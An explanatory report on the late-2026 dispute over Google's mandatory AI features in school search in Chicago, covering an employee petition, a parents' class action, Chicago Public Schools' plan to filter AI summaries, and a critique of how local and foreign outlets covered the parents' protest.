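In November, more than 550 Google employees signed the petition for AI-free school search that Carrillo and Schmitz reported. According to Ortutay and colleagues, the petition asked the company's leaders to let schools refuse the AI in Search and keep the rest.

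The petition was partly about Google's reputation. It called the press reporting of the decision "poor" and complained that the coverage made Google "look like we're punishing schools for not using AI". But it also said that many students, parents and educators had real concerns, and that employees had a duty to listen to them.

The more than 550 people who signed the petition are a very small share of Google's workforce, and reports don't show how many of them work on Search. Their signatures are still some evidence that the change is technically possible, since people who build Google's products, or work near those who do, presumably wouldn't ask for something they thought impossible. The petition would be more useful to the company's leaders if it included an estimate from the Search engineers of how long the work would take.

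### The class action and the call for an investigation

On December 1, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas, the Associated Press reported. The suit is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A press release from the parents' lawyers at Tech Justice Law, *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), describes the group as millions of American families. If a judge allows the case to proceed as a class action, it could cover parents in Chicago.

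The parents allege that Google knowingly supplied schools with defective products and used its monopoly in education to force AI on them. They are also suing Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. One of the four legal groups behind the suit, EdTech Law Center, also represents the family in *Emma v. Google*.

The parents are asking for an order that would remove Gemini from Google's education products, and they want no money. The order goes well beyond what the protesters asked of Google in November, which was to let schools refuse the AI in Search. It would take Gemini away even from schools that like it, and teachers who find Guided Learning useful would lose that too.

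Google said it would review the claims. It described its tools as "designed to support classroom learning—not maximize screen time or engagement", and said schools could manage access and set "digital curfews". It did not mention a way to turn off the AI in Search, the control at issue.

A court is unlikely to resolve the case before Google's restriction begins in early 2027. Class actions often take years, and the judge must first decide whether millions of families, in districts with very different rules on AI, have enough in common to sue together.

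Three Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar of Texas, Becca Balint of Vermont and Pramila Jayapal of Washington, were among the lawmakers who asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They wrote that Google appears to be "using its dominance as a search engine to coerce schools". They were concerned about competing companies as well as children, arguing that Google was getting ahead of other sellers of AI tutoring by forcing Guided Learning on schools.

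That adds to the monopoly argument Lina Khan made in early November, because whether rivals get a fair chance matters a lot in antitrust law. A company would find it harder to sell CPS an AI tutor if every student already had Google's version in the search box. But the letter came before Guided Learning in Search was generally available, and a school could choose the ordinary version of Search instead. Neither agency is required to open an investigation when members of Congress ask for one.

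None of this has moved Google so far. It has not changed the rule since its clarification on November 3.

### The committee meeting of December 3

CPS announced its plan to block AI summaries in Google Search at a meeting of the school board's Student Success Committee on December 3. Karen Zaccor, the board member working with IFPS on a resolution about AI, asked for an update. Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, said his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then use them across the district, Kelleher reported.

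Wagner also told the committee that CPS had begun to look at other search engines. "We're already having some conversations with some of the folks out there," he said, without naming anyone. It makes sense to pursue both the filter and an alternative, since the filter could stop working at any time and a district of more than 300,000 students needs time to choose a new search engine.

The district was also working with the Council of the Great City Schools, a coalition of large urban districts, on a policy to bring to the board. Parents had asked for a clear, consistent policy. It isn't known what it will cover or when the board will see it.

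CPS also has a financial reason to start with the filter, since updating one it already has should cost much less than anything that requires new contracts or staff training. The $150 million the district had counted on from the state did not come through before the legislature's fall session ended that same day, and Kelleher wrote that layoff notices were likely to follow on Friday.

The week of testing was due to end around December 10. It is not yet clear whether the filter passed or has reached every school. Until it reaches them all, Chicago students searching from school accounts may still see the summaries.

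### Did the protest influence CPS?

The order of events is the best evidence available.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | CPS tells teachers it has dropped the Gemini plan for high schools |
| November 3 | Google announces its restriction |
| November 9 | CPS says it has not decided how to respond |
| By November 10 | CPS is blocking generative AI on student accounts |
| November 11 | About 30 people protest; CPS says it is exploring ways to suppress AI Overviews |
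| November 13–16 | AI Overviews disappear from student devices in Los Angeles |
| December 3 | Zaccor asks for an update, and Wagner announces the filter |

The protest may have only given a reporter a reason to ask CPS again, without changing the district's position. The main evidence that it influenced CPS is that the district went from having no decided response on November 9 to "actively exploring all options" on November 11, as parents were preparing to rally. But the two statements are compatible, because a district can explore its options before it decides anything, and Seminera also wrote that CPS had yet to plan its response.

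CPS had other reasons to act. It had already blocked the chatbots, and it would have looked odd to forbid Gemini while leaving AI Overviews, which a Gemini model writes, at the top of many searches. Google's announcement forced the district to choose anyway. Los Angeles then showed that a very large district could hide the summaries and keep the links, which must have made doing the same easier to defend in Chicago. Fairfax had hidden the summaries without waiting for an ultimatum or a protest.

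The parents had a more direct route to CPS through the school board. Wagner described the filter in answer to a question from Zaccor, an ally of IFPS. At least 11 winners of the November board election had signed the group's pledge, so the district's staff had good reason to expect the question. IFPS built that support independently of the November 11 protest, through several months of letters, public comments and candidate pledges.

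CPS would therefore probably have tried to filter the summaries without the protest, though perhaps a little later or less publicly. The longer campaign by IFPS is more likely to have influenced the district, but its effect is hard to separate from the pressure that Google itself created. If CPS first asked its technology staff or its filter supplier about AI Overviews before November 9, the protest can't have started the work. IFPS could request the relevant emails under the Illinois Freedom of Information Act, which covers school districts.

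## How Chicago media covered the protest

At least four Chicago outlets covered the protest, but only Chalkbeat is known to have had a reporter there. Axios and CBS published previews, and Focal News published an unsigned article a day later. In December, Board Rule, a newsletter about the city's school board, wrote about the AI in Google Search but did not mention the protest.

| Outlet | Published | Reporter at the protest | Main emphasis |
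|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Chicago | November 9 | No, it ran beforehand | Chicago parents joining a national protest |
| CBS Chicago | Before the protest | Unclear | The plan to protest Google's search restriction and its AI |
| Chalkbeat Chicago | Evening of November 11 | Yes | Growing opposition to AI in classrooms |
| Focal News | November 12 | Unclear | The risk that students would lose Google Search |
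| Board Rule | December 4 | Not about the protest | The filters CPS promised |

The Chicago Sun-Times, the public radio station WBEZ, the neighborhood news site Block Club Chicago and the city's other television stations may have covered it too. No report from any of them has been found, but a 20-second item on the evening news is easy to miss. WTTW had reported on the district's enrollment and the board election that fall, and FOX Chicago had interviewed Creswell about the moratorium pledge, so both newsrooms knew the background. Kelleher linked to a December 2 Chicago Tribune article on the parents' lawsuit, so the Tribune did cover the wider dispute.

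The protest also came at a bad time for education reporters. Google had announced its restriction on Election Day, and Chicago was still counting votes for its first fully elected school board when the parents rallied. On Chalkbeat's list of Chicago stories, the protest story appears next to one about four board races that were too close to call on election night. In one race, 145 votes separated the top two candidates more than a week later.

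### Two previews

Eng's article appeared on Monday afternoon, two days before the protest, under the headline "Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy". The headline gave the impression that the protest was already happening, but Eng wrote in the first sentence that parents "will join" activists on Wednesday. Eng gave the time and place, linked to the organizers' invitation and explained that Google had conceded on Gemini but not on AI Overviews, a distinction that several larger outlets never made.

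Eng quoted four people on the new policy: Creswell, Khan, Sanders and Mamdani. All four opposed it, and only Creswell was from Chicago. Eng quoted no students or teachers, and no parents from outside IFPS.

Eng also left out *Emma v. Google*, although the lawsuit had become public only the week before and the organizers had put it near the top of their invitation. The preview was short, and Eng may have preferred to focus on the dispute over search. But someone who read only the Axios article could have thought the parents were worried about homework and company power, not a child's safety. Eng also omitted the invitation's claim about student data, which is easier to defend because the invitation gave no source for it.

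The headline of CBS News's preview referred to a "search block," but its one-sentence description covered both the restriction on search and the AI built into it. The article included a video about a parent rally. CBS may have filmed outside Google's office on Wednesday and added the footage afterward, or the video may only have described the plans.

The CBS News article about the district was probably the more useful of its two. By November 10, it had reported that CPS was blocking generative AI tools on student accounts. A day earlier, Eng had written in Axios that New York and Los Angeles had AI moratoriums "but not CPS", without mentioning a block. Both statements were true, but someone who read only Axios would have thought that CPS was doing less than it was. Chalkbeat linked to the CBS article when it reported the block.

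In early December, CBS News reused the rally video with an article about the class action against Google. The plaintiffs came from eight states, and it is unclear whether any of them had been at the Chicago rally. A viewer could easily have assumed that the Chicago parents were the plaintiffs.

### Chalkbeat at the scene

Seminera wrote Chalkbeat's report and took the photograph that ran with it. The headline quoted the protesters' chant, but the article opened with opposition to AI in classrooms across the country and turned to the protests in the second paragraph. It then gave CPS's position, followed by what Seminera saw as the underlying question of how far technology companies should be involved in public education.

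This order suited Chalkbeat, which has newsrooms in several cities and many readers who don't live in Chicago. It also meant readers learned early that CPS had not yet planned its response. Seminera gave one clause to Google's explanation for the restriction, that AI is too embedded in search to be separated from it. Eng had given readers a reason to doubt that explanation by mentioning the "-ai" query.

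According to the photograph's caption, school board members were among the protesters, which is perhaps the most important local fact in any of the coverage. The board, unlike Google, can adopt a moratorium, so Chicago readers would have wanted to know which members came. Their names would also have shown whether the parents had won over any members who had not signed the pledge.

Reese Mackey's remarks probably also came from Chalkbeat, because TechSpot printed them in an article that drew on Seminera's report. The known coverage of the Chicago protest quotes no other student.

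Chalkbeat returned to the subject in December with a national article. Altavena began with the example of a search for "mitochondria", which brings up an AI Overview with a diagram and a short list of what mitochondria do. The worry is that a child who sees this will be less inclined to look through the results below or open a book. The example explains the parents' complaint better than the chant did, because it shows that the complaint applies even when the summary is useful and cites respectable sources.

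The article's online description refers to "anger and resistance" from the Chicago and Los Angeles school districts. "Resistance" is fair, since CPS had announced its filter a few days earlier. "Anger" describes the parents, or Kelly Gonez in Los Angeles, better than it describes anything CPS said in public.

### The unsigned article

Focal News credited its article to "The Chicago Focal staff", a byline taken from the name of its Chicago edition. It named the New York Times as the source of a remark by Chris Phillips of Google, but it did not say who had interviewed Kimberly Tobin, the Burroughs Elementary parent, or who had questioned CPS and Google. Its staff may have done this work themselves, or they may have rewritten another outlet's article without naming it.

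The Tribune is an obvious candidate for the original source of Tobin's remarks, but no Tribune article containing them has been found, and the original, if there is one, could have appeared elsewhere. A misquotation might help to find it. Focal News quoted Phillips as saying that search and AI are "deeply engrained", while the quotation from the Times has "deeply integrated". If another outlet made the same mistake earlier, Focal News probably copied that outlet.

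The article has other errors. It listed Google Classroom among the tools that Google would turn off until administrators enabled them, but that default applied only to Gemini in Classroom. A parent could have concluded that students were about to lose the site where they hand in homework. Focal News also wrote that CPS was trying to suppress the search engine's "default AI mode", while Seminera took the same CPS statement to refer to the AI Overview, a different feature.

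Focal News is still worth reading because it printed the fullest version of CPS's statement. It also quoted Tobin's view that schools should use technology "for a purpose", which was more moderate than most of what the organizers said. Its headline, "Chicago Students Could Lose Google Search as District Weighs AI Ultimatum", was accurate.

### How other sites retold it

Coverage outside Chicago was simpler and less accurate. In the statement Focal News printed, CPS said it "would like to continue" giving students Google Search "without the AI component" and would look for another search engine only if that proved impossible.

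TechSpot turned this into the headline "Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search than be forced to accept AI". The headline is partly fair, since the statement implies that CPS would look elsewhere if Google Search with AI were the only version available. But TechSpot left out the option CPS wanted most, which was to keep Google Search without the AI. CPS was still pursuing that option in December. CPS had also made its statement to reporters, not to Google.

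Thubron's article contradicts itself on the same point. Thubron first writes that CPS "will simply use a different search solution", but three paragraphs later writes that CPS "has yet to respond", and then gives the statement correctly, with its condition. Readers who finished the article would have learned that the headline was too strong, but many people read only headlines. The article's link to Chalkbeat ends in a tag naming ChatGPT, so Thubron probably found Seminera's report through the chatbot, though the tag doesn't show that AI wrote any of the article.

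A day later, the Polish outlet PC Format covered the story in *„Hej Google, niezła próba. Nie chcemy twojego Gemini* (2026), which cites TechSpot. Its headline presents the protesters' chant as the Chicago schools' reply to Google. The first paragraph correctly attributes the chant to demonstrators but repeats that CPS would simply switch search engines. TechSpot had written that critics accused Google of "essentially blackmailing schools", but PC Format made the accusation itself in a subheading.

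| Outlet | What the headline told readers about CPS | How accurate it was |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, by November 10 | It was blocking generative AI on student accounts | True of chatbots, but AI Overviews remained |
| Focal News, November 12 | It was weighing an ultimatum, and students could lose Google Search | Accurate |
| TechSpot, November 12 | It would rather lose Search than accept AI | Left out its first choice, Google Search without AI |
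| PC Format, November 13 | It told Google, "We don't want your Gemini" | Wrong, because protesters chanted this |

The retellings also changed what the protest was about. Chalkbeat's summary in its list of stories connected the protest to the demand that CPS pause generative AI for three years, and Focal News reported that demand along with two others addressed to the district. TechSpot described moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles but not the one Chicago parents wanted. In the summary of their NPR story, Carrillo and Schmitz reported only one request from the protesters in all six cities, for Google to offer schools search without AI.

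Dropping the moratorium made CPS look like the parents' ally, and the PC Format headline made it seem that the district had adopted its critics' slogan. But IFPS had fought the district's Gemini plan in August, and in November it was still asking the school board to impose rules that CPS had not proposed.

Another headline seems to have been wrong in the opposite direction. For Sanders's "extortion" remark, Eng linked to a Government Technology article whose web address includes the words "google reverses decision to turn off search". Google had only clarified that schools could refuse Gemini and keep Search. Anyone who took those words literally would have wondered why parents were still protesting on November 11.

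### Whose side readers heard

Google had a fair chance to make its case but made little use of it. It answered Eng's questions only with a link to a blog post, so Eng used a company remark from 2025. Focal News reported a Google statement about step-by-step help for students and noted that the statement did not address the protest or the loss of search.

Reporters could still have included more of Google's side without its help. Eng did not mention that Gemini would be off for students until a school turned it on, the part of the announcement most favorable to the company. Eng also repeated that AI Overviews are wrong about 10% of the time but left out Google's objections to the test behind that figure. Google has disputed other research in specific terms, telling Education Week in July that Common Sense Media had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" to test its search AI.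 An objection like that would have helped readers judge the evidence, though it wouldn't have explained why schools must accept the summaries.

Coverage presented CPS as undecided, which was accurate in November. The district responded to the press through a spokesperson's statements, so nobody explained how CPS might remove the summaries or how long it would take. Kelleher's article in Board Rule supplied much of this by covering the December 3 committee meeting and quoting Ed Wagner, the chief information officer. The article would have been more useful if it had mentioned the November protest, because readers new to the subject could not tell that parents had been asking for such a filter.

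Students were the group most affected by the dispute, but the known coverage quotes only one, Mackey. Mackey spoke well, but was at a protest against AI and could hardly represent classmates who find it useful. Chalkbeat had reported on high schoolers who spent the summer drafting an AI playbook for the district, so reporters knew where to find students with a different view.

The coverage includes no parents who disagreed with the protesters. In August, Axios had reported a "mixed reaction" to the pledge among school board candidates and described it as a sign of a wider national divide. In November, Eng reported that 11 of the winners had signed but did not mention what the other ten thought. It isn't clear how many Chicago parents want more AI in their children's classes, and reporters were unlikely to find them at a protest.

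Many parents probably hold views in between, and Kelleher found one at the December meeting. Jennifer Toure's young children had mentioned at home that they "watched TV" or did an online Khan Academy lesson at school, and she was surprised that nobody had told her. Toure asked the district to be open and to protect the youngest children, but also to adopt policies that are "realistic for the world our children are growing up in".
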